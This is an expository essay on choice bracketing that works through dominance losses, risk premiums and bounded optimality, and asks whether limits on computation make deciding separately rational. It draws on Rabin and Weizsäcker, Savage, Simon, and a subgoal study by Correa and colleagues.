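# Whether computational limits make narrow bracketing rational for capable agents

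## Deciding separately and deciding together

Choice bracketing is the way an agent groups its decisions when it evaluates them. An agent here is anything that chooses between options in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Economists and psychologists have studied bracketing mostly in people, and have found that people tend to make decisions one at a time, even when the combined result is one nobody would have chosen. But deciding separately takes much less thought. For an agent with limited time and computing power, that saving may outweigh the harm from worse combined results. Whether the same would hold for agents far more capable than people is an open question.

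A bracket is a set of decisions that an agent evaluates together. *Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999) introduced the umbrella term "choice bracketing" and distinguished two ways of handling many choices. An agent brackets broadly when it picks the best combination across all of them at once, and narrowly when it makes each choice without regard to the others. Suppose the agent has a utility function u, which gives every overall result a number for how good it is. Faced with several sets of options, a narrow bracketer takes the option with the highest u from each set, as if it would get nothing else. A broad bracketer adds up the options in every possible combination and takes the combination whose total has the highest u. Both have the same preferences and differ only in whether they apply them to single options or to combined totals.

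Two decisions interact when the value of a choice in one depends on what the agent chooses in the other. For instance, how much risk a saver should take in a pension fund depends on what else the saver owns. If no decisions interact, the utility function is additively separable, meaning it is a sum of one term per decision, and the best choice in each decision taken alone is also part of the best combination. Narrow bracketing can therefore do harm only when decisions interact, and interactions are not always visible.

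### The Tversky and Kahneman pair

The standard demonstration comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). In the version that Rabin and Weizsäcker, in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, put to their participants, a person faces two decisions on the same sheet of paper and knows that both will count towards the final payment. In the first decision the options are:

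- A: a sure gain of £2.40
- B: a 25% chance of gaining £10, and otherwise nothing

In the second they are:

- C: a sure loss of £7.50
- D: a 75% chance of losing £10, and otherwise nothing

Many people choose A and D, and neither choice looks odd. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, predicts this pattern because it holds that people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. A simple utility function with that shape illustrates this. Let the utility of a gain be its square root, and the utility of a loss be minus the square root of its size. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For B this is 0.25 × √10, or about 0.79. B's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent values as much as the gamble, is therefore £0.63. A pays £2.40, so the agent takes A. For D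 the expected utility is about −2.37, which makes its certainty equivalent a loss of £5.63. C costs £7.50, so the agent takes D.

The problem appears when the payments are added up. The random draws in B and D are independent, and their four possible combinations give the following outcomes.

| Combination | Joint result | Expected value | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | sure loss of £5.10 | −£5.10 | −2.26 |
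| A and D | 25%: gain £2.40; 75%: lose £7.60 | −£5.10 | −1.68 |
| B and C | 25%: gain £2.50; 75%: lose £7.50 | −£5.00 | −1.66 |
| B and D | 6.25%: gain £10; 37.5%: nothing; 56.25%: lose £10 | −£5.00 | −1.58 |

B with C offers the same chances as A with D, but every outcome is £0.10 higher, so anyone who prefers more money to less must prefer it, whatever their attitude to risk. This makes A with D a dominated combination. The dominance is first-order stochastic dominance, which compares the probabilities of ending up at each level (the two combinations depend on different draws, so A with D might still pay more on a given day). Rabin and Weizsäcker also measure the size of the dominance. One combination dominates another by an amount δ if F₁(x + δ) ≤ F₂(x) for every x, where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the probabilities of ending with x or less under the first and second combinations. Here δ, the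 dominance loss, is £0.10.

The last column of the table shows that an agent with the square-root utility function would choose B and D if it bracketed broadly, because it would see that it was deep in losses whatever it did and would gamble on both. A more risk-averse agent might choose B and C, or even A and C. The best combination depends on the agent's preferences, but it is never A and D for an agent that wants more money. Rabin and Weizsäcker know of no theory of utility that would let a broad bracketer choose A and D over B and C. They also prove that almost any narrow bracketer whose attitude to risk changes with the sums involved can make the same kind of mistake.

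In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment 60% of participants chose A and D for small real stakes, and 73% did so for large hypothetical ones. Rabin and Weizsäcker found less of it with real money, 28%, but again about 60% when they multiplied the stakes by a hundred and made them hypothetical. They then offered the four combinations directly, as one choice among AC, AD, BC and BD. The share choosing A with D fell to nil in the laboratory and to 6% in a survey of the American public. So people can see the ten pence perfectly well once somebody else has done the adding. (In another of the survey's examples 29% still chose the dominated combination when they saw it laid out, and Rabin and Weizsäcker admit that they do not understand why.)

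Choosing A and D in this pair rules out broad bracketing but does not show that the chooser bracketed narrowly, and the other answers are little evidence either way. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, avoided this problem by letting people divide budgets in three settings: investing under risk, sharing money between others, and shopping for fictitious goods whose value the experimenters had fixed. Depending on the setting, 40–43% of subjects behaved consistently with narrow bracketing and 0–16% with broad bracketing. After they adjusted for how much behaviour each model rules out, narrow bracketing best described 74% of subjects.

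These figures show that the habit is common, but not whether it is sensible, because they leave the cause open. In an earlier draft, Ellis and Freeman (2020) listed several possible causes, including that people may not know how to bracket broadly, may not realise that it would leave them notably better off, or may prefer the simpler task. People also bracket narrowly for self-control, as when they set a daily work goal so that a busy Tuesday cannot make up for a lazy Monday. *Goals and bracketing under mental accounting* (Koch and Nafziger, 2016) models this motive, which is distinct from avoiding the effort of thinking.

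### Savage's small worlds

Asked why most people bracket narrowly, Freeman told Simon Fraser University (2024) that the best possible decisions would take account of every choice a person faces in life. Broad bracketing on that scale is very hard, while looking at the options in front of one is easy. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972) had met the same difficulty in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, while laying the foundations of expected utility theory.

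Savage uses an omelette to show how any chain of decisions can be treated as a single choice of plan. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, still in its shell. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. If a rotten egg ruins the omelette, the cook will face a new decision about breakfast. Savage includes that later decision in the first one by treating "break it into the bowl, and if that goes wrong have toast" and "break it into the bowl, and if that goes wrong take the family to a restaurant" as separate options. This method has no built-in stopping point, and at the limit a person makes only one decision, about how to live.

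Savage used the proverb "Look before you leap" for choosing the whole plan now, and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it" for leaving later decisions until later. Savage called the first approach "utterly ridiculous" when carried to its extreme, because no human being could come close to doing it, even for a picnic or a game of chess. The task is so large because the options multiply across decisions. An agent facing thirty decisions with two options each considers sixty options if it takes the decisions separately, but more than a billion combinations if it lists them all.

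Savage's solution was to use both proverbs. The agent plans ahead only within a "small world", a problem simple enough to think through, and leaves other decisions until they arise. But Savage thought that choosing the small world was a matter of judgement and experience, and that there were no complete general principles for it.

Savage partly described what a good small world would be like. In his example, Jones is deciding whether to buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. The convertible is worth its fragility only if Jones manages to arrange a long holiday somewhere warm. Jones would buy neither car if illness in the family seemed likely, but would gladly buy one if inflation seemed likely. Each outcome in the small world therefore stands for many possible outcomes in the larger one, which depend partly on Jones's later decisions.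 A cash prize is likewise an opportunity to choose among many purchases, and Savage suggests letting the best of them stand for them all. In this way, an agent can take some account of what lies outside a small world through the values it puts on the outcomes inside it.

Those values can mislead. Suppose Jones thinks a sunny summer and a wet one are equally likely, and a convertible is worth 300 to Jones in a sunny summer and 100 in a wet one. If the convertible is the prize in bets on the weather, Jones will bet as if the chance of sun were 75%, since half of 300 is three times half of 100. By Savage's formula, an event's small-world probability is its true probability weighted by what the prize is worth in that event. The distortion disappears if the prize's value does not depend on the event, as when the event is the draw of a numbered ticket from a drum, which has no bearing on the rest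 of anyone's life. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled this way, but the general condition for avoiding the distortion seemed impossible to check without taking the larger world seriously, which the small world was meant to avoid.

No one can consider all their decisions together, then, so every real decision takes place inside some bracket. Savage's argument justifies leaving most of life out of a decision, but it does not justify treating the two decisions in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment separately. Both were on the same page, with only four combinations to compare, so participants could easily have considered a small world containing both.

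### Two standards of rationality

How far an agent ought to go in making its decisions together depends on which of two standards "ought" refers to. Under the first, the agent ought to make the choice that would be best if thinking took no time or computation. Under the second, it ought to use the procedure for choosing that is best given the time and computation that thinking takes.

Herbert Simon's 1976 paper *From substantive to procedural rationality* distinguishes two kinds of rationality. Behaviour is substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals in the circumstances, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Finding the cheapest diet that meets given nutritional requirements has one substantively rational answer, whoever is looking for it, while the procedural question is how to find it. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through twenty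 cities has about 60 million billion routes to choose from. Simon saw no point in prescribing a best solution to such a problem if no procedure can find it with an acceptable amount of computing. Such problems call for an efficient way of finding good solutions. Expert chess players search in this way. Studies found that they seldom look at as many as a hundred branches before moving, and that they stop when they find a move that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing.

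"Good enough" describes what people do, however, and leaves open whether another procedure would have served them better. In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a stricter test: maximise expected utility after subtracting the utility lost to deliberation. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian saw a difficulty in applying this test to each decision separately, because the agent must also work out how much thought each decision deserves, and that is often harder than making the decision.

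In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian therefore apply optimality to programs instead of individual actions. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program its machine can run would do better in its environment. They contrast this with perfect rationality, where the agent takes the best action at every instant. No agent can achieve that outside trivial environments, because computation takes time. They also contrast it with calculative rationality, where the agent eventually arrives at the choice that would have been right when it began to deliberate. A calculatively rational chess program finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Bounded optimality has the advantage that some program can always achieve it, at least when the set of programs is finite. More recently, *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) has proposed judging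 AI agents in a similar spirit, by whether their decisions are reasonable given the information, time and resources they had.

Whether narrow bracketing is rational depends on the standard used. If thinking takes no time or effort, broad bracketing can never do worse by the agent's own preferences, because the combinations a broad bracketer compares always include the one a narrow bracketer would pick. Choosing A with D is therefore a mistake under this standard.

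Under the second standard, choosing A with D may or may not be a mistake, regardless of the ten pence. It depends on how well the program that produced the choice performs over everything the agent is likely to meet. A program that takes each decision alone will sometimes pick a dominated combination, but it could still be the best program for its machine if harmful interactions between decisions are rare in its environment and looking for them is slow. If they are common, or if a quick check would catch most of them (such as adding together any two gambles that arrive on the same page), then a better program exists and the narrow one fails the standard. Choosing the best combination exactly is provably intractable for some kinds of problem, which limits what any program can do, but there are many options between perfect joint choice and ignoring the other decision altogether. The verdict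 also depends on the machine, since the best program for a slow machine may be a poor one for a machine a thousand times faster.

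## How much ignoring interactions can cost

In Tversky and Kahneman's pair of decisions, choosing A with D costs ten pence. The loss is that small only because of the payoffs they chose. Rabin and Weizsäcker showed that the most a narrow bracketer can lose on a single pair depends on how much its attitude to risk changes between the two decisions.

They measure that attitude by the risk premium, the expected value an agent would give up to be rid of a gamble's risk. It equals the gamble's expected value minus its certainty equivalent. Suppose an agent's utility for a payoff is the payoff's square root, and the agent judges each payoff as if it had nothing else. A coin flip for 0 or 100 has an expected value of 50 and an expected utility of 5, so its certainty equivalent and its premium are both 25. Adding 100 to both outcomes leaves them equally far apart but lowers the premium to about 4.29,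 because the flip now has an expected value of 150 and a certainty equivalent of about 145.71.

Suppose this agent faces two decisions, each with its own coin:

- a sure 26, or a flip for 0 or 100
- a sure 145, or a flip for 100 or 200

The agent takes the sure 26 because it values the first flip at 25, and it takes the second flip because it values that flip at 145.71, more than the sure 145. These choices leave it with 126 or 226, at equal chances. The opposite choices, the first flip and the sure 145, would have given it 145 or 245 at equal chances. The dominance loss is 19, about a tenth of what the better combination pays on average. The agent gives up 24 in expected value to avoid the first flip but refuses to give up 5 to avoid the second, which is just as risky.

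Nobody in this example loses money or seeks risk, so the mistake can occur without the switch from caution to gambling that prospect theory predicts. The harm also exceeds 19. With this utility function, a broad bracketer would take both flips, which it values as much as a sure 193, but it values the narrow bracketer's combination at only 172.

### The general result

Rabin and Weizsäcker's Proposition 1 extends the example to almost any attitude to risk. If adding a fixed sum to every outcome of some gamble changes the agent's risk premium by more than δ, then there is a pair of independent two-option decisions in which narrow bracketing costs the agent δ for sure.

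The proof builds the pair. Let L be the gamble, with expected value m, and let M be the same gamble with a sum s added to every outcome. Call their premiums π(L) and π(M), and suppose that π(L) is the larger, as in the example (if it is the smaller, swap the roles of L and M). The certainty equivalents are then m − π(L) for L and m + s − π(M) for M. Pick a small amount e and offer the agent these decisions:

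- a sure m − π(L) + e, or L
- a sure m + s − π(M) − e, or M

The agent takes the sure payment in the first, which is slightly better than L, and the gamble in the second. Since M has the same distribution as L plus s, the agent's total is distributed as

L + m + s − π(L) + e.

The opposite choices would have given it

L + m + s − π(M) − e.

The second total is higher by π(L) − π(M) − 2e. The difference between the premiums is more than δ, so a small enough e makes the loss at least δ. In the coin-flip example the premiums differ by 20.71, and rounding the sure payments to 26 and 145 reduced the loss by 1.71, to 19.

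The proof assumes only that the agent can rank all gambles, prefers more money to less and has a certainty equivalent for each gamble. It does not assume that the agent maximises expected utility, so the result also covers agents that overweight small probabilities. The idea also applies beyond gambles. Fallucchi and Kaufmann, in *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers*, show that if a narrow bracketer will pay more for a bundle in one choice than in another, it can be offered two simultaneous choices in which it buys the bundle at the higher price and sells it at the lower one.

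### Which agents escape

An agent is safe from this construction if its risk premium for a gamble never changes when a fixed sum is added to every outcome. Among agents that maximise expected utility, only those with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) have this property. A risk-averse CARA agent's utility function can be written as −e^(−rx), where x is the payoff and r measures how risk-averse the agent is. Adding s to every outcome multiplies every utility by e^(−rs), which doesn't change how the agent ranks its options.

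An independent gamble in another decision is just as harmless. If X and Y are independent, the expected value of e^(−r(X+Y)) is the expected value of e^(−rX) times that of e^(−rY). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the certainty equivalent of X + Y is the certainty equivalent of X plus that of Y. An agent that picks the best option in each decision therefore also picks the best total, and broad bracketing can't improve the result. With r = 0.01, for example, both coin flips above have a premium of about 12. The agent values the first flip at 38, so it takes the flip over the sure 26. It values the second at 138, so it takes the sure 145, which completes the combination that the square-root agent missed.

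Rabin and Weizsäcker left open which agents outside expected utility theory are equally safe. In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) identified all the safe agents, given mild conditions such as continuity. The safe agents are those that value each gamble at a weighted average of the certainty equivalents that various CARA agents would give it, using the same weights for every gamble. Such an agent can be cautious about some gambles and keen on others, so safety does not require a single degree of caution.

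Deciding separately is safe only if every decision uses the same rule. Mu and colleagues prove their theorem for two people who choose separately on behalf of one organisation, such as a bank's trader and the administrator who insures its building. Suppose the trader is risk-neutral, the administrator is a CARA agent with r = 0.01, and each must choose between a sure amount and a coin flip that pays 0 or 100. The trader turns down a sure 49 for the flip, and the administrator turns down the flip for a sure 39. The bank gets 39 plus a flip, when the opposite choices would have given it 49 plus a flip. Either rule would have prevented this loss if both people had used it.

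All of this depends on the gambles being independent. For example, the same CARA agent might face two choices. In the first, it can take a sure 40 or a bet that pays 100 if a coin lands heads. In the second, it can take a sure 40 or a bet that pays 100 if the same coin lands tails. Each bet alone is worth 38 to the agent, so if it makes each choice separately, it takes the sure payment twice and gets 80. Taking both bets would have paid 100 however the coin landed. A risk-seeking agent that values each bet alone at more than 60 makes the opposite mistake, turning down a sure 60 twice and getting 100 instead of 120.

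When gambles can be correlated, only risk-neutral agents can evaluate each one separately without risking a dominated combination of choices. The expected value of a sum of gambles is the sum of their expected values, even if the gambles are correlated, and no other way of valuing gambles that respects dominance has this property. Rabin and Weizsäcker derive this result by restating a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together guarantee a loss.

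The everyday form of this error is passing up a hedge, which is a gamble that pays when something else goes wrong. In *Too risky to hedge*, Zheng and Zhou (2025) asked people what they would pay for a lottery ticket, such as a 50% chance of €10. They then gave the same people a risk that the ticket would exactly cancel, and asked again. According to expected utility theory, the more someone dislikes risk, the less they should pay for the ticket alone and the more they should pay for it as a hedge. In the experiment, people who offered little for the ticket alone also offered little for it as a hedge.

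### How large the loss can get

With square-root utility, the loss grows in proportion to the stakes. If every payoff in the coin-flip example were ten times larger, the agent would lose 190.

For other utility functions, Rabin and Weizsäcker's Proposition 2 gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The bound, K, is the distance between the agent's utility function and the closest CARA curve over some range of payoffs. This distance is the widest horizontal gap between the two graphs, which is an amount of money. If the agent maximises expected utility and its utility function is smooth and increasing, then for any amount below K, there is a pair of independent decisions within that range where ignoring interactions will cost the agent at least that amount. Each decision is between a sure payment and a gamble with two outcomes.

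K rises as the range of payoffs widens, and for almost all the utility functions that economists commonly use, it rises without limit. Rabin and Weizsäcker call this a strong result but add that narrow bracketing becomes less plausible as the payoffs grow. They estimated a typical utility function from the choices in their survey of the American public, and found K to be $183.40 for payoffs between a loss of $1,550 and a gain of $2,500. This figure is only a rough guide to what a real person could be made to lose, because the survey's stakes were hypothetical and the estimate assumes that everyone has the same preferences.

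The loss also depends heavily on how much of its existing wealth the agent takes into account. Suppose the square-root agent has savings of 10,000 and takes the square root of its total wealth in each decision, while still ignoring the other decision. Its premium is then 0.0622 for the flip between 0 and 100, and 0.0616 for the flip between 100 and 200. The most it could lose through this pair of flips is about 0.0006, whereas the agent that judged each payoff alone could lose almost 21. So a narrow bracketer with a smooth utility function can lose very little on small stakes if it takes its existing wealth into account. But Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that most of the evidence on people's attitudes to risk concerns gains and losses judged one choice at a time.

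### Brackets between narrow and broad

An agent might give most of its attention to the total and only a little to each decision alone. Rabin and Weizsäcker represent this by having the agent maximise

α × (expected utility of the total) + (1 − α) × (sum of the expected utilities of each decision's payoff alone),

where α lies between 0 and 1. Full narrow bracketing is α = 0, and α approaches 1 as bracketing becomes fully broad. Proposition 3 states that for any α below 1, if the utility function is smooth and not CARA, there is still a pair of independent decisions in which the agent chooses a dominated combination. The first term pulls the agent's attitudes to risk in the two decisions closer together but does not make them equal, and any remaining difference can be exploited. The proposition sets no minimum loss, however, and the proof works with small gambles, so the loss may be tiny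 when α is close to 1.

It is unclear how many people fall between fully narrow and fully broad bracketing. Zheng and Zhou estimated the degree of narrow bracketing for each of their participants and found clusters at both extremes, with a substantial share in the middle. Zhang (2021), in *A Theory of Choice Bracketing Under Risk*, notes that Ellis and Freeman put only about 5% of subjects in the middle in the 2020 draft of their study. Zhang also objects on theoretical grounds that an agent that mixes the narrow and broad evaluations has to carry out both, so partial narrow bracketing of this kind saves no thought.

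An agent can also fall between narrow and broad bracketing by evaluating some decisions together and leaving others out. In *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, Ke and Zhang (2026) study an agent with several sources of income, such as a salary, investments and rent. The agent sorts the sources into brackets, calculates the certainty equivalent of the total income in each bracket, and adds these up. They call the agent consistent with dominance if it always prefers the better distribution of total income and is indifferent between two ways of getting the same distribution.

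When income sources can be correlated, the agent is consistent only if it behaves as though they were all in one bracket. A risk-neutral agent does this however it groups its income, because the expected values of its brackets add up to the expected total. When all the sources are independent, an agent can also be consistent by using the same CARA utility function in every bracket. An agent with any other preferences can still be inconsistent if it puts salary and investments in one bracket but leaves out rental income.

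Merging brackets helps in a limited sense. Ke and Zhang find that, when all other sources pay nothing, an agent respects dominance on exactly those sets of sources that fit inside a single bracket, provided the agent is described by the coarsest brackets that match its choices. The agent that brackets salary and investments together, and rent separately, therefore respects dominance on salary and investments but not on investments and rent. If it merges its two brackets, it respects dominance on every set. In general, one agent respects dominance wherever another does exactly when the other's brackets are the same as its own or subdivide them. Two agents whose brackets cut across each other cannot be ranked this way, and the ranking does not measure how often an agent errs or how much it loses.

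Bracketing income sources separately can also lead an agent to pay for a change that makes no difference to its income. The square-root agent values two independent flips for 0 or 100 at 25 each, or 50 in all, if they come from separately bracketed sources, but it would value a single source with the same distribution of total income at about 73. Ke and Zhang show that agents whose absolute risk aversion falls as their gains rise prefer a single source in this way, and that finer brackets strengthen the preference.

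### Where people go wrong

Rabin and Weizsäcker's experiments suggest that the error arises when people have to add up the payoffs themselves, since very few chose A with D once the four combinations were listed with their totals. The same effect appeared in another part of their survey, where respondents chose between a sure gain of $850 and an even chance of winning $100 or $1,600, and between a sure loss of $650 and an even chance of losing $1,550 or winning $100. About 40% took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give an even chance of −$700 or $950. The opposite choices give an even chance of −$550 or $950. When Rabin and Weizsäcker listed the combinations, the share fell to 3%. Across the survey, people with a degree or a college mathematics course did not do significantly better, which led Rabin and Weizsäcker to doubt that the difficulty of the sums caused the error.

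Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, used even simpler sums and no gambles. They paid online workers to decode strings of letters, a job designed to become more tiresome as it goes on. One group chose between decoding 15 strings and 30. A second group had to decode 15 and chose whether to decode 15 more, so both groups had the same options for total work and pay. In one of the study's two scenarios, the first group wanted an average of $2.88 for the extra 15 strings, while the second wanted only $2.07. A third group, with no compulsory strings, wanted $2.31 to decode 15. The second group apparently priced the extra strings without taking into account the 15 they already had to do.

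Bracketing broadly here took little more than adding 15 to 15, and Fallucchi and Kaufmann conclude that their workers cannot have been making the best use of limited mental effort. That conclusion is convincing if this choice is judged alone, but less so if the workers were following a general habit of considering only the options in front of them. Such a habit could save effort overall and still lead to a mistake in an easy case.

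### Bad pairs exist, but how common are they?

The propositions show that a bad pair of decisions exists for almost every narrow bracketer. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they do not address how often such pairs occur in practice or how much people lose by them. In their proofs, they choose the sure payments based on the agent's certainty equivalents, and there is no reason to expect payments in ordinary life to be set that way. Someone trying to exploit the agent would set them that way, but Rabin and Weizsäcker also leave open whether businesses want to do this and are able to.

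The coin-flip example illustrates the difference. Suppose the two flips stay the same, but the sure payment is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100 in the first decision and any amount from 100 to 200 in the second. The square-root agent then chooses a dominated combination in about 2% of cases, and loses about 7 on average when it does. Averaged over all cases, its dominance loss is roughly 0.15 per pair of decisions, compared with 19 when the payments were chosen to make it lose.

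These figures depend on the gambles and the range of payments, and one bad pair among many decisions is enough to make the whole set dominated. They also exclude choices that are worse by the agent's own preferences but not dominated. Rabin and Weizsäcker note that measuring the full loss would require knowing the agent's actual preferences and the decisions it faces.

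## When the saved deliberation is worth the loss

A small model of an agent's preferences and the interactions between its decisions is enough to calculate the full loss from ignoring those interactions and to compare that loss with the deliberation needed to avoid it.

Suppose a firm runs n projects with the same staff and decides how much effort, x, to put into each. On its own, a project is worth x − x²/2, which rises to 1/2 at x = 1 and falls after that. But the projects also interfere with each other, so each pair reduces the firm's total by t times the product of their two effort levels, where t is between 0 and 1.

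A narrow bracketer sets x = 1 for every project, because that is the best level for a project that shares no staff. Every project then collides with n − 1 others, and each collision reduces the total payoff by t, or t/2 per project involved. With s = t(n − 1), the narrow bracketer gets (1 − s)/2 per project.

A broad bracketer puts the same effort into every project, since they are all alike, and gets

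x − (1 + s)x²/2

per project. This is highest at x = 1/(1 + s), where it equals 1/(2(1 + s)). The narrow bracketer therefore loses s²/(2(1 + s)) per project. As a share of the best result, the loss is simply s². With t = 0.01, it grows as follows.

| Projects | s | Narrow, per project | Best, per project | Loss as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01% |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.455 | 1% |
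| 101 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 1,001 | 10 | −4.5 | 0.045 | 10,000% |

The interaction between any two projects is the same in every row. Nothing in the model is random, so the loss is certain, and the narrow bracketer's combination is dominated whatever the agent's attitude to risk.

An agent that studied only one pair of projects would badly underestimate the loss from ignoring interactions. Ignoring the interaction between two projects loses about 0.0001, so adding up the losses for all 500,500 pairs among 1,001 projects would suggest a total of about 50. The actual loss is about 4,550 because each project collides with all the others, and while s is small, doubling the collisions roughly quadruples the loss.

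The result also depends on the interactions all having effects in the same direction, as they do when many projects share staff or many purchases draw on one budget. Suppose instead that in a random half of the pairs, the two projects help each other by the same small amount. With 1,001 projects, a narrow bracketer would then get about 0.50 per project when about 0.56 was available. The interactions are as numerous and as strong as before, but they mostly cancel out.

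### The price of a wider search

The broad bracketer above had a formula, but an agent without one has to search. Suppose it can choose among k effort levels for each of n projects. It sorts the projects into groups of g and evaluates every combination within each group, ignoring the other groups. Each group has k^g combinations and there are n/g groups, so the whole search takes (n/g) × k^g evaluations. Narrow bracketing is the case where g = 1, and broad bracketing is the case where g = n.

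Each group's solution is x = 1/(1 + t(g − 1)), which accounts for collisions inside the group but ignores those outside it. The table shows the results for twelve projects with t = 0.1 and ten effort levels. The last column assumes that one unit of value is worth £1,000.

| Group size | Effort per project | Total value | Evaluations | Price per evaluation below which widening to this size pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
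| 1 | 1.00 | −0.60 | 120 | |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 600 | £2.28 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 4,000 | £0.22 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.78 | 30,000 | £0.02 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 2.40 | 2 million | £0.0003 |
| 12 | 0.48 | 2.86 | 1 trillion | £0.0000000005 |

Each price is the gain in value over the row above, divided by the extra evaluations. Moving from single projects to pairs, for example, raises the total by about £1,096 and takes 480 more evaluations, so it pays if an evaluation costs less than £2.28. In general, widening from groups of g to groups of h pays when the price per evaluation is below

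(V(h) − V(g)) / (E(h) − E(g)),

where V is the total value and E the number of evaluations. The break-even price falls at every step, so the agent can keep widening its groups until it reaches a row whose price is lower than what it actually pays, and stop there.

An agent that pays 1p per evaluation should stop at groups of four. It spends £300 on searching and is left with about £1,475. Full joint optimisation would have added another £1,082 of value, but the search would have cost £10 billion.

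Saving deliberation does not always justify the narrowest bracket, even when thinking is expensive. With single projects, the firm loses £600 before paying for any evaluations, and it would have lost nothing by leaving every project alone. Pairs beat doing nothing only if an evaluation costs less than 83p. Between 83p and £2.28, pairs are better than single projects, but doing nothing is better than either.

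The totals in the table are approximate for a search over ten levels, because they let x take any value. If the levels were 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the search would pick 0.8 for both groups of three and groups of four. The total would be 1.54 in both cases, so moving from three to four would not increase it. A single group of twelve would bring the total to 2.85, nearly the full amount.

A bigger reservation is that the evaluation counts are for an agent that knows nothing about the structure of its problem. Trying every option takes the trillion evaluations, but this particular problem can be solved with much less computation, for example by charging every project the same price for its use of staff and adjusting that price. An agent with a better method would face quite different break-even prices.

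Repetition can also make a wider search worthwhile. Suppose the firm faces the same twelve decisions repeatedly and can store the answer, so it only has to search once. At 1p per evaluation, moving from groups of four to groups of six adds £19,700 to the search cost but earns about £625 more each time, so it pays for itself on the 32nd occasion. Moving from groups of six to a single group of twelve would take about 22 million occasions to pay for itself.

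To use the break-even rule, an agent also needs to estimate what a wider search would gain, but it can't calculate the last row of the table without solving the whole problem. Russell and Subramanian saw this difficulty in deciding how much thought each decision deserves. The rule is more useful to the agent's designer, or to an agent with long experience of similar problems, than to one facing a problem for the first time.

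### Subgoals and the cost of planning

People seem to consider how hard a route is to plan when they break it up. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, give the example of someone who has to get from work to the post office and has rarely made that trip. Going by way of a familiar café may be a little longer, but it is easier to plan. Their theory is resource-rational, meaning it predicts that people will act in the way that makes the best use of limited time and computing power.

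The theory has three levels of optimisation, one inside another. At the lowest, a search algorithm looks for a route from the current place, a, to a subgoal, z. The score for this stretch is

R(a, z) = −(expected number of steps) − (expected running time of the search).

At the middle level, the agent picks the sequence of subgoals with the best total score. The value of being at a, when the final goal is still ahead, is therefore

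V(a) = the highest value of R(a, z) + V(z),

where z can be any of the available subgoals or the goal itself, and V is zero at the goal. At the top level, the agent chooses which places to have available as subgoals. The best set is the one that gives the highest V on average over all the trips the agent might make. Since the same subgoals serve many trips, they work like the firm's stored answer.

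Splitting a route into two stretches can greatly reduce search. With ten options at each of twelve steps, an exhaustive planner has up to a trillion sequences to consider, while two searches of six steps have only two million in total. These counts match the last two rows of the firm's table, but the loss from splitting is different. A traveller plans the second stretch from the place where the first one ends, so splitting the trip adds no distance if the subgoal lies on a shortest route. The firm decides each of its two groups of six without any information about the other. Subgoals therefore divide a problem while still passing information between its parts, so people's skill in choosing them is not evidence that narrow bracketing is sensible.

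Whether a subgoal saves any deliberation also depends on how the agent searches. Correa and colleagues compared several algorithms on a simple grid. A subgoal halfway along the route helped breadth-first search, which explores places in order of their distance from the start. It also helped iterative deepening, which tries routes of up to one step, then up to two, and so on. But it made a random walk slower, because a random walker may well reach the goal without passing through the halfway point.

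To test the theory, Correa and colleagues had people learn their way around small networks of eight locations. Each person got one of 30 networks, which were drawn at random from a much larger set so that the results would not depend on a few hand-picked layouts. The locations appeared as icons in a random order around a circle, and during a trip people could see only the connections from their current location. Everyone made 30 trips of two or more steps. Between these, they made 30 one-step trips, which the researchers chose to even out how often people visited each location. Otherwise, people might have named a place as a subgoal just because they had been there often.

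Afterwards, each person planned ten trips and chose a location to visit along the way. They then went through the same trips again and said which location, if any, they would set as a subgoal. Correa and colleagues excluded people who had taken very inefficient routes, which left 806 in the analysis.

The table compares how well different theories predicted the answers, using likelihood-ratio statistics. These measure the improvement over random guessing, so higher is better. The two rival theories leave out the effort that planning takes. According to one, people choose parts that make good routes short to describe, and according to the other, they look for clusters of closely connected places.

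| Theory | "Set as a subgoal" | "Visit along the way" |
|---|---|---|
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 |
| Short descriptions | 3,930 | 3,073 |
| Clusters | 3,679 | 3,056 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 687 | 1,822 |
| Betweenness centrality | 5,598 | 4,666 |

When the planner searched by iterative deepening, the planning-cost theory did best among the theories that derive subgoals from their purpose. It did worst of all when the planner used a random walk. Correa and colleagues had announced the comparison between iterative deepening and short descriptions before they ran the experiment, so they probably didn't pick that algorithm because it fit the results.

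Betweenness centrality, in the last row, fits better still. It measures how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places. It makes nearly the same predictions as the iterative-deepening model with far less computation, so people may be using something like it as a shortcut. But it still takes a lot of computation, because it requires the shortest routes between every pair of places, and Correa and colleagues doubt that their participants worked those out. The theory accounts for the computation used to plan with a set of subgoals, but not the computation used to find the set.

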